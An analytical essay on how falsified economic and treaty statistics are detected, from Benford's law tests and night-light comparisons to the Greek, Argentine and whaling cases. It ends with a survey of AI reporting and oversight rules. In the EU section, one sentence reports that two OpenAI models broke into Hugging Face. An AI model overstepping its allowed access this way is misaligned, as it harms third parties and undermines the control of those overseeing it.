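Outsiders can't check most economic statistics against physical samples, but the published numbers sometimes contain signs of manipulation. People who invent figures often choose unnatural digits, and those who adjust figures often stop just short of a limit. Statistical tests for these patterns cost little and don't need the government's cooperation.

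### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, small first digits are much more common than large ones. According to Benford's law, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30.10% | 17.61% | 12.49% | 9.69% | 7.92% | 6.69% | 5.80% | 5.12% | 4.58% |

The astronomer Simon Newcomb discovered the pattern in 1881, and the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938, as Harford (2011) recounts in *Look out for No. 1*.

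Steady growth produces the percentages in Benford's law. Suppose a country's GDP is 1 billion and grows by 5 percent a year. It takes 14.2 years to reach 2 billion, and until then the figure begins with 1. Growing from 9 to 10 billion takes 2.2 years. Growing from 1 to 10 billion takes 47.2 years, after which the first digit returns to 1 and the cycle repeats, so GDP begins with 1 for 30.1 percent of the time and with 9 for 4.6 percent.

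Michalski and Stoltz (2013), in *Do countries falsify economic data strategically?*, give two more reasons to expect economic data to follow Benford's law. Numbers combined from many different sources tend to follow it, and data that follow it still do after a change of units, such as conversion into dollars.

Benford's law applies only to numbers that spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten. Adult heights in metres nearly all begin with 1, and annual growth rates fall in too narrow a range. Telephone numbers don't follow the law because someone assigns them. Precincts rarely record more than a few thousand votes or fewer than several dozen, so there was no reason to expect precinct vote counts in Chicago and Milwaukee to follow the law in the 2020 US presidential election. Some people nevertheless claimed that the first digits of those counts revealed fraud.

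### The chi-square test

Even honest data never match the law exactly. The usual way to judge whether a mismatch is too large is the chi-square statistic. For each digit, take the difference between the observed count O and the expected count E, square it and divide by E, then add up the nine results:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose a finance ministry publishes 200 figures.

| First digit | Expected | Observed | (O − E)² / E |
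|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2 | 40 | 6.78 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 30 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 24 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 22 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 20 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 13.4 | 18 | 1.58 |
| 7 | 11.6 | 17 | 2.51 |
| 8 | 10.2 | 15 | 2.26 |
| 9 | 9.2 | 14 | 2.50 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 17.9 |

With nine possible first digits, data that follow the law give a total above 15.5 about 5 percent of the time. The ministry's total of 17.9 is over that threshold, so its figures fail the test. Data that follow the law would give a total at least that high about 2 percent of the time.

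The result depends heavily on the number of figures. If the ministry had published 100 figures with the same proportions, the total would have been 9.0 and they would have passed. In *How Much Is Too Much?*, Cano-Rodríguez (2025) calculated what share of the figures in a dataset would have to be fake for the average result to reach the threshold, assuming that fake figures begin with each digit equally often. The share is 39 percent for 100 figures, 13 percent for 1,000, and only 0.43 percent for a million. A small dataset can therefore pass despite extensive fabrication, and a huge one can fail because of a trivial quirk.

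Cano-Rodríguez proposes reporting, alongside the test result, the share of fake figures that would produce the observed mismatch. For 100 figures with a chi-square of 14, which is a pass, that share is 34.6 percent. The pass is therefore weak evidence that the figures are genuine, though the result doesn't mean that anyone faked a third of them.

### The Greek figures

Rauch, Brähler and colleagues (2011), in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, applied Benford's law to data relevant to the deficit rules, which EU governments report to Eurostat. According to Muller (2011) in *Statistics could have detected manipulated Greek finances*, they used about 130 values per country per year over eleven years, including total debt, government cash reserves and the pensions of retired civil servants. Greece's data deviated most from the law. Harford reports that data from Romania, Latvia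 and Belgium were also abnormal, while data from Portugal, Italy and Spain were not. The Greek figures for 2000, the year before Greece adopted the euro, were especially odd.

Muller argued that such a test could have provided an early warning. But the paper appeared in 2011, after the 2009 scandal, when everyone already knew that the test should flag Greece. If first digits contained no information about honesty, Greece would have had a 1 in 27 chance of ranking worst among the 27 countries, so its position is moderately good evidence for the method. The rest of the ranking is less encouraging. Romania, Latvia and Belgium have had no comparable scandal, and Italy looked clean even though, as Michalski and Stoltz mention, it had also been accused of tampering with its deficit before joining the euro.

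A warning based on one year's data would also have been weak. Cano-Rodríguez's results imply that a set of 130 values would typically fail the test only if about a third of them were fake. With eleven years of data, that share falls to around 11 percent, but the warning would come too late to be an early one. The test would have missed the clearest Greek falsification, because the false interest adjustment (€45 million) and the true one (€495 million) both begin with 4.

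In *Deficit versus social statistics*, a 2014 follow-up, Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues compared the deficit data with social security statistics, which governments have less reason to falsify. In 26 of the 27 EU countries, the deficit data were considerably further from Benford's law. They concluded that governments widely report incorrect deficit data. The comparison is useful because it holds the country constant. But nearly every country showed the same difference, so even honest deficit data may fit the law less well than social security statistics do.

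### Countries with a motive

Michalski and Stoltz tested groups of countries instead of single ones. They took 69,287 first digits from the quarterly balance of payments figures that 103 countries reported to the IMF for 1989 to 2007. The data as a whole followed Benford's law. They then sorted the figures by how vulnerable each government was to bad news. A government that fixes its exchange rate is vulnerable because investors who see a growing deficit with the rest of the world may pull out their money and force a devaluation.

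Figures from countries with fixed exchange rates failed the test, while those from countries with floating rates passed. Among countries with fixed rates and relatively large foreign holdings of their shares, data that followed Benford's law would show a mismatch as large as the one found about four times in ten million. Removing any single country did not change these results. Poor statistical work is unlikely to explain the failures, because many countries switched between fixed and floating rates during the period, and the result held without the countries with the weakest institutions.

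Repeated first digits could have produced false alarms. If a country's trade deficit is 2.1 billion in one quarter, it is likely to be 2.2 or 2.3 billion in the next, so the first digit often stays the same. The chi-square test assumes that the figures are independent, so this repetition can register as a departure from Benford's law. Michalski and Stoltz therefore tested 1,000 random samples, each containing a tenth of the figures. The countries with fixed exchange rates still failed too often.

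This is the best digit-based evidence that governments falsify economic data when they benefit from doing so, but it cannot identify which government lied, in which quarter or by how much. Some of the effect may also come from officials moving figures just below a round number, as shops do with prices, for example by reporting a deficit of 2.01 billion as 1.99 billion.

### Failures without falsification

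Nye and Moul (2007), in *The Political Economy of Numbers*, found that GDP figures from the mostly rich countries of the OECD followed Benford's law, but some from the developing world did not. They called the deviations "consistent with deliberate manipulation", but weak statistical offices or faulty currency conversions could also cause them. Michalski and Stoltz found no such deviations in the balance of payments data from countries outside the OECD.

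The IMF working paper *Benford's Law and Macroeconomic Data Quality* (Gonzalez-Garcia and Pastor Campos, 2009) compared the results of digit tests with the IMF's own ratings of countries' data. It found no convincing link between failing the test and a poor rating. GDP data from Finland and Japan failed, although the IMF rates both countries' statistics highly. A sudden shift in an economy can cause a failure, and the paper concludes that failing the test is not a reliable sign of poor data.

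Michalski and Stoltz point out that the lack of a link with ratings of statistical competence may also fit their own account, in which governments falsify data strategically. A government with excellent statisticians can still lie. This is a fair point about large groups of countries, but it gives no reason to suspect Finland of falsifying its data.

### Passing the test

Benford's law still holds when the units change, so data can follow it despite some kinds of fraud. If a government inflates every figure by 10 percent, the effect is the same as changing the units, and the data pass the test. Holz (2013), in *Quality of China's GDP Statistics*, found that China's GDP data follow the law. He concluded that the statistics bureau either makes little use of its ample opportunities to falsify data or knows about such regularities when it does, but the test cannot show which.

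Bernard Madoff, the American financier who ran a huge investment fraud, invented his fund's monthly returns. Harford says the returns were compatible with Benford's law, and an analysis by Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Stockopedia's *Benford's Law*, also found that they would have passed. ephorie's *How to Catch a Thief* disagrees, because about 39 percent of the returns began with 1. Falkenblog's (2008) count of 171 returns shows that the result depends on the test. The excess of 1s is about three times the standard error, but a chi-square test on all nine digits gives about 13, short of the 15.5 needed to fail, so the invented returns passed the standard test. The extra 1s may also be weak evidence of fraud, since a steady fund's monthly returns fall in a narrow range.

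Newer tests use more of each number's digits. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) examines the values that traders declared to customs. Some traders' values followed the law in their first digits but looked highly suspicious once the tests included the later digits. Rounding can make honest values look suspicious, so the paper offers a version of the tests that gives fewer false alarms but detects slightly less fraud.

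### Last digits

In large, unrounded numbers, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about 10 percent of the time. People are bad at imitating this when they make numbers up. When the sociologist Andreas Diekmann asked volunteers to invent statistical results, the first digits of the invented figures roughly followed Benford's law, but the later digits did not. Researchers at Columbia University applied a similar idea to the results of Iran's 2009 presidential election. They calculated that a fair count had less than a 0.5 percent chance of producing both such uneven last digits and so few numbers ending in two non-adjacent digits, such as 62.

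Last-digit tests don't need data that span several powers of ten, but they fail when figures have been honestly rounded, because rounding produces too many 0s and 5s. They also detect only numbers that a person made up. If an official cuts every figure in a spreadsheet by 7 percent, the last digits stay random.

### Bunching at a threshold

Manipulated figures tend to bunch on the favourable side of a limit that carries a reward or a penalty, as Chinese pollution readings and the sperm whale lengths that Japan reported did.

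Bunching can also occur without manipulation if people can control the real quantity precisely. A government that expects a deficit of 3.2 percent of GDP can postpone building a motorway and end the year at 2.9 percent. Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, used data from 1970 to 2017 to estimate what EU countries' deficits would have looked like without the 3 percent limit. With the limit, about 20 percent more of the observations fell in a broad range around it. Over 80 percent of these extra observations would otherwise have been larger deficits. They interpret the shift as governments responding to the rule, with budget balances improving by an average of 1.5 percent of GDP.

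Some of that improvement was presumably creative accounting, such as France's payment from France Télécom, and some of the Greek figures were false. But the balances ranged from a deficit of about 4.5 percent to a surplus of 3.5 percent. Governments that only wanted to meet the limit on paper would have reported deficits clustered much more tightly just below 3 percent.

*Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) uses first digits to test for manipulation where a cutoff decides who gets a benefit and scores take only separate values, such as whole numbers. Like other Benford tests, it is limited because short or tightly constrained datasets may not follow the law even without manipulation.

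### Growth that is too smooth

Unmanipulated statistics fluctuate because the thing they measure fluctuates and because surveys are imprecise. Suppose an economy's true annual growth rate is 6.8 percent in every quarter, and survey error typically moves the estimate by 0.3 percentage points. Each estimate then has about a 26 percent chance of landing within 0.1 points of 6.8. The chance that twelve in a row do so is about one in ten million, so a country that reports such a run has probably adjusted its figures.

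Legitimate adjustments, such as removing seasonal swings or averaging several months, also produce smooth series. Investigators therefore need to know how the statistical office processes its data before they can draw any conclusion from a test for smoothness.

A smoothness test called the bias ratio worked better than Benford's law on Madoff's returns. It compares the number of small gains with the number of small losses. A manager who turns small losses into small gains will have too few small losses. Riskdata (2009), a risk software firm that sold the test, found that Madoff's returns failed it, but the firm published this after the fraud had come out.

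### Night lights

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official GDP with the light that satellites recorded at night. Light usually increases as an economy grows, and governments can't easily fake it. This method checks the figures against an outside measurement rather than testing the figures alone. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

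Suppose a 10 percent increase in light goes with 3 percent more reported GDP in democracies but about 4 percent more in autocracies. Then either autocracies' economies produce less light as they grow or their governments exaggerate. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent.

An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, finds that none of the other differences it considers between autocracies and democracies explains the gap. These include electrification, urbanisation and economic structure, which can affect light, and the capacity of statistical offices. The gap is also larger before elections and in years of low growth, which suggests manipulation. Martinez explains in Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*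 that the exaggeration is concentrated in government spending and public investment. It is absent from figures that other countries can check, such as foreign trade, and differences in street lighting would not produce that pattern.

Using democracies as the honest baseline is more questionable. Chan, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, and co-authors used night lights to show that democracies over-report growth too. An overstatement of around 1 percent was associated with a 0.5 percent rise in support for the governing party. If democracies exaggerate, the 35 percent estimate measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies, and the total exaggeration by autocracies is larger.

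The estimate is also an average over many regimes. It implies that a country reporting 7 percent growth overstates it by 1.8 points, whereas the tax and electricity data for China pointed to about one point. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that observers could apply a "satellite correction" to official figures, which might push governments to improve their reporting. But a correction based on the average would also lower the figures of an autocracy that reports honestly.

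### How many of the flagged countries are honest

Suppose 10 of 210 countries falsify their data, and a test catches 60 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest countries.

| | Countries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying | 10 | 6 |
| Honest | 200 | 10 |
| Total | 210 | 16 |

Ten of the 16 flagged countries, or 63 percent, are honest. The test wrongly flags one honest country in 20, but there are so many honest countries that it flags more of them than countries that falsified their data. If 50 countries falsified their data, the test would flag 30 of them and 8 honest ones, so only 21 percent of the flagged countries would be honest.

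An analyst who runs enough tests on enough data series will find something suspicious in almost any country's figures, even honest ones. A country that reports honestly has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one of 20 independent tests if each has a 5 percent false alarm rate.

Requiring a country to fail two different tests has the opposite effect. If the tests err independently, both will flag about 4 of the 10 falsifiers but an average of only 0.5 honest countries. *Assessing Economic Data Quality* (Adiboina, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that could be combined this way, including Benford's law, volatility analysis, satellite data and online prices. Concentrating on countries with a strong motive to falsify also helps, because a larger share of them are likely to be doing so.

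### From a failed test to an audit

A failed test justifies an audit, in which someone compares the reported figures with the records behind them. Stockopedia quotes an accounting example in which a digit test turned up an unusual number of refund cheques of similar size. Customers might have had good reasons to ask for refunds, so the test alone didn't prove fraud. When investigators looked through the account, they found that the financial officer had set up sham insurance companies in her own name and was sending the cheques to them.

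Eurostat had no power to take that second step in Greece before 2010, so a failed digit test would only have given it another reason to send questions to the Greek authorities.

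## What exposed the false figures, how long it took and what followed

An audit requires someone who suspects a figure and has the right to see the records behind it. In most of the cases so far, nobody met both conditions. In the table, the years to proof run from the first false report until evidence that the figure was wrong became public. Such evidence does not necessarily show that anyone lied.

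| What was reported | Size of the gap | Years to proof | Who first doubted it | What proved it | Change of government first? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whale catches, from 1948 | A third of about 534,000 whales left out | 45 | Rival whalers, early 1950s | The fleets' own records | Yes | None |
| Greek deficits for 1997 to 2003 | 1.6 to 2.9 points of GDP a year | About 6 | Eurostat, from 1994 | An audit by the new government | Yes | Legal proceedings, closed in 2007 |
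| Greek deficit for 2008 | 5.0% of GDP, later 9.4% | Under 1 | Eurostat | Finance ministry files | Yes | None |
| Argentine inflation, from 2007 | 8.4% a year, against 20.1% in online prices | About 4 | Private economists, 2007 | Supermarket websites | No, but the correction followed one | IMF censure; suspended prison sentences |
| Chinese coal use, from 2000 | Up to 17% too low | Up to 14 | Researchers using provincial totals, by 2012 | The state's own census | No | None |
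| Liaoning's revenue, 2011 to 2014 | About 20% too high | About 5 | Central inspectors, 2014 | The governor's admission | Yes, in the province | A public rebuke |
| North Korean plutonium, 1992 | Between grams and kilograms | Under 1 | IAEA inspectors, 1992 | Samples from the plant | No | A request to comply |
| CFC-11 production, from about 2012 | Emissions up by 13,000 tonnes a year | About 5 | Atmospheric scientists | Air measurements | No | None, but China closed some illegal plants |

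### From doubt to proof

People usually had doubts years before anyone had proof. Rival whalers suspected the Soviet fleets about 40 years before the disclosure, and Eurostat was asking about Greek military spending ten years before the audit. These doubts rested on gossip from other crews, odd catch rates or totals that did not match, all of which could have had innocent explanations.

The plutonium and CFC-11 cases moved faster because the measurements that raised the doubt also largely settled it. The North Korean samples showed within a year that the declaration was wrong, though thirty-four years later the IAEA still doesn't know by how much.

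Who first notices a violation depends partly on who is harmed. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) argues that treaty bodies rarely uncover violations entirely on their own. Victims can uncover them with little effort if they can see both the harm and its source. Argentine shoppers could see both, and private economists were contradicting the official index within a year. Whalers could see that humpbacks were disappearing, but not who was killing them. People can't feel a slightly thinner ozone layer, so only those with instruments could notice the CFC-11.

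The IMF fits this account less well. Dai names it as one of the few organisations with the resources and authority to detect violations itself, yet in Argentina private economists and a doctoral student detected the false figures. The IMF found a breach four and a half years after the government took over the statistics institute. But Dai was writing mainly about exchange rates and loan conditions, which creditor governments have more reason to watch than a consumer price index.

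Reviewers who saw something wrong often lacked the power to pursue it. Eurostat visited Greece ten times but could not examine a hospital's accounts. The whaling commission lacked the will as well as the power, and its scientists dealt with Soviet data that made no sense by leaving most of it out. The IAEA used its right to demand a special inspection, but North Korea refused to let the inspectors in.

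The scientists who detected the CFC-11 emissions had no authority over anyone, yet the emissions fell sharply within about a year of their paper. It probably helped that the Chinese authorities could close illegal factories without admitting any wrongdoing of their own.

### When the correction waited for a new government

The full extent of the whaling, Greek and Argentine misreporting came out only after a political change, whereas the coal and CFC-11 cases came out without one. In Moscow, Athens and Buenos Aires, at least some people in central government seem to have had better figures than the ones they published. Correcting the published figures would have meant admitting this, which is the most likely reason for the difference. Nobody has shown that China's central government had better figures for coal or CFC-11, where much of the hidden activity took place in small mines and illegal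 factories. Liaoning is a smaller example of the first pattern, since the governor who admitted the fraud took office after it. North Korea has had no change of regime and has never accounted for its plutonium.

This explanation rests on a few cases, and some of them don't fully fit it. Cavallo's online prices discredited Argentina's index while the government responsible was still in power, although the index stayed false until that government lost an election. Eurostat got the old Greek government to raise its reported deficit for 2007. Japan's sperm whale lengths lost credibility without any upheaval in Japan, but only because the Soviet records had become available for comparison.

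Coincidence may also play a part, because democracies change governments every few years and a falsification that lasts a decade will probably end after an election anyway. But a new leader from the same side is not enough to end one. Cristina Fernández de Kirchner succeeded her husband as Argentina's president in December 2007, and the inflation figures stayed false for another eight years.

New governments also have reason to exaggerate the faults they find, because they can blame their predecessors for them. In 2009 the finance ministry under Greece's new government assigned €2.5 billion of hospital debts to a single year without justification. Liaoning cut its GDP figure by more than the tax data seemed to warrant.

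### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

Syria's declaration follows the pattern closely. From 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the treaty banning such weapons, could not confirm that the declaration by Bashar al-Assad's government was accurate or complete, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026). The treaty's members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but the missing weapons were found only after Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. The new government had given them access to sites and documents. By October it had submitted about 100,000 documents, Jeles (2026) reported for the state news agency in *Syria submits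 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*. The OPCW also confirmed the first destruction of such weapons since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). On 24 November the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

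At the UN Security Council in June, Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly. The new government benefits when its predecessor looks bad, but physical evidence such as a rocket is harder to dispute than a revised budget. How much went undeclared is still unknown. France told the Council that the find was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme, Global Issues reports.

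### Penalties

None of the governments in the table paid a fine for these figures. The EU introduced such fines only after the Greek scandals. Guillermo Moreno, the Argentine official who oversaw the takeover of the price index, received a suspended sentence 17 years later, and a court may still annul it. Proceedings against the statistician who sent Eurostat the corrected Greek deficits lasted 15 years in the Greek courts.

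Better detection alone would have done little to deter false reporting here, because the punishment was close to zero even for a liar who was certain to be caught. Lost trust may have hurt Greece and Argentina far more than any formal sanction, but its effects are hard to separate from those of the deficits and the inflation themselves.

### Cases nobody discovered

The table includes only falsifications that were discovered, so it is very little help in estimating how common falsification is. Historians would have eight cases to study if 10 governments falsified a figure and 80 percent of them got caught, or if 100 did and 8 percent got caught. To tell these situations apart, they would need to know the chance of detection, which they can't work out from the detected cases.

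The selection also distorts the patterns. If a government began falsifying a figure in 2000 and proof takes 45 years, the case cannot appear in a table like this until 2045, so exposure looks faster than it is. Doubts seem to precede proof partly because people rarely investigate a figure that nobody doubts, and because they forget suspicions that were never proved. Governments that never lose power can keep their files closed, and some of them may have falsified figures for decades.

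Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that nobody can measure how well states keep their agreements in general. But in a footnote they wrote that the whaling convention's members had "complied fully with the quotas", and that the whale population had crashed because the quotas were too high. The article appeared in the spring, and that November Alexei Yablokov told the conference in Texas what the Soviet fleets had really caught.

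Prompt reporting was also a poor guide to whether the figures were true. *Clean Ships, Clean Ports, Clean Oceans* (National Research Council, 1995) lists the whaling convention as one of only three agreements, out of eight, with high rates of reporting, though it warns that filing reports is not a reliable sign of obeying the rules.

One way to avoid the selection problem is to check everyone, including those nobody suspects. China's switch to automatic air monitors did this because it covered honest and dishonest cities alike. Satellites provided a similar check on oil slicks from ships. They detected more than 90,000 slicks over five years, but the authorities had received reports of only 474 of them, or about 0.5 percent, according to an investigation by the Guardian and Watershed Investigations listed by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

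### Mitchell's study of oil tankers

Oil from ships also offers an unusually good comparison between two ways of writing a rule. Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo filled some of its tanks with sea water for ballast and washed out the others. The water mixed with the oil still clinging to the tanks, about 0.4 percent of the cargo, and the captain pumped the mixture into the sea. An average tanker discharged 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, according to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*.

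MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, limited oil discharges and required large tankers to have equipment that reduced them. Within 50 miles of land, tankers could discharge only clean ballast. Further out, they could discharge up to 60 litres of oil per mile, but no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity on any one ballast voyage, which is under 7 tons for a tanker that carries 100,000 tons. Depending on its age, a large tanker needed separate ballast tanks that never hold cargo, a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water, or both.

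The industry preferred the discharge limits, which were cheaper to meet than a requirement for separate tanks. Mitchell puts the cost of the tanks at $5 million per ship plus $1,500 per voyage, while careful handling of the waste could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. That saving mattered less to independent shipowners, however, because they carried other people's oil.

Yet Mitchell found in *Regime Design Matters* that the equipment rule produced "dramatically higher levels of compliance". Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave shipowners strong financial reasons to cheat. Mitchell therefore attributes the difference to the design of the rules.

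An inspector in any port could check whether a ship had the required tanks, and the port's government could detain a ship that lacked them. Proving an illegal discharge was harder, because someone generally had to spot it from an aircraft or a naval vessel. If the ship had broken the 60-litre limit outside the coastal zone, only the country where it was registered could prosecute. Inspectors had one cross-check, because a tanker that arrived to load oil with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its waste on the way. But by then the oil was in the sea, whereas the equipment rule could stop a violation before the ship left the yard.

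The two rules differed in several ways, including how visible violations were, how severely governments could punish them and how much enforcement cost, so the study can't show how much visibility alone contributed. Installing equipment also doesn't guarantee less pollution, because a crew still has to operate a washing system properly. The OECD cites an estimate that illegal routine discharges still put more than eight times as much oil into the sea every year as the Exxon Valdez spill did, though that figure isn't limited to tankers.

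Tankers, unlike finance ministries, also have to call at foreign ports, where the inspectors work for another government. A rule about equipment works only if the people it constrains can't easily defeat the equipment. Chinese cities had the required air monitors in plain sight, but officials in Xi'an stuffed gauze into theirs.

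## What AI developers and governments now report, and who checks it

Most rules on AI reporting resemble the tanker discharge limits more than the equipment rule, because under them companies describe conduct that few outsiders can see. The reporting chain is shorter than in the older cases. Companies report to a regulator or on a public website, and the chain usually ends there because no treaty yet requires states to report AI training. The table lists the main rules as of December 2026.

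| Rule | What companies report | To whom | Who can check | Maximum penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and their risks | AI Office | AI Office, which can test models | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, risk summaries, incidents | The public and a state agency | Attorney General, with no right under SB 53 to test models | $1 million per violation |
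| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | The public and a new state office | The new office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal framework | Early access to models (voluntary) | Federal agencies | The agencies, by testing | None |
| Hiroshima framework | Answers to a questionnaire (voluntary) | OECD, which publishes them | Nobody in particular | None |
| Chinese rules | Safety assessments, details of algorithms | Internet regulator | The regulator | Loss of registration, 100,000 yuan |

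### The EU's threshold

The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, within two weeks. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, this duty can begin while the developer is still planning the training, because it has to allocate chips well in advance. A legal briefing on Mondaq explains that the developer must also keep a record of how it estimated the FLOP figure.

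The AI Office can learn little from the compute figure about what a model can do. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills some of that gap. Companies that sign it agree to send the Office a plan for managing severe risks, a report on each high-risk model before its release, and reports of serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

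The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A Commission spokesman said in September that the Office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

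The Act applies this fine to companies that supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a request, whether intentionally or negligently, so the AI Office doesn't have to prove that anyone lied. On paper, the Office has much more power over an AI company than Eurostat had over a Greek hospital in 2009.

The Office's unit that evaluates models, however, had only 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also depends on companies to tell it when something goes wrong. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the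 European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高. The Commission now runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who could supply inside evidence that air samples and digit tests can't.

### California's rule on false statements

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Their transparency report for each new model must give its release date, languages, intended uses and similar details. But the law doesn't require them to report how many operations they used, so they can keep private the figure that determines whether it applies to them. The legislature seems to have noticed the problem, because it told the state's technology department, which reviews the law's definitions each year, to consider whether outsiders could verify them.

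Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All developers above the compute threshold have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger.

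SB 53 bars these developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that sincerely believes a careless claim can still break the law. But a company that has barely tested its model will find it easier to claim good faith than one that has recorded an alarming result.

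The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one could apparently make a false statement without risking this fine. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million and no good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

If a false safety claim lets a company release a model early and earn an extra $10 million, a single $1 million fine won't deter it, even if it is certain to get caught. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, so a €10 million gain isn't worth the risk if the chance of the maximum fine exceeds 3.3 percent. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, as Spain's was for its deficit figures. Lost customers could cost a company more than either fine.

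SB 53 does not give any state office the right to test a model. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but these reports and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals, so an outsider who knows about an incident will have trouble finding out whether the company reported it. SB 53 does protect employees working on these risks if they report violations to the Attorney General.

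### Other state laws

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law but creates a dedicated oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Before the final amendment, Hochul's office announced penalties of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to a briefing on Mondaq.

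US states have also begun to regulate outside checks. In September 2026 California passed one law that sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems and another that creates a registry of AI auditors, which need not exist until January 2029 (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). Illinois passed a law in July that requires major developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Fox-Sowell's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that, after several incidents with AI agents, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024.

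### Washington's unpublished framework

President Biden's executive order of 2023 required companies to tell the US Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In June 2026 Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), which sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Agencies measure the models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order says that the arrangement does not authorise a mandatory licence. CAISI, a federal testing centre, already had voluntary agreements to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according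 to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Testing a model reveals much more than reading a company's description of it. But the public can't see the benchmark, and the White House had not released its framework for testing AI models a month after finalising it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

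Congress could also remove some of the reports that states require. A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

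### China, the Hiroshima framework and the missing treaty

Chinese rules concentrate on services offered to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must assess its safety and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. A 2024 technical standard sets unusually specific requirements for the assessment. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The questions mostly concern forbidden content, such as incitement against the state, rather than dangerous abilities.

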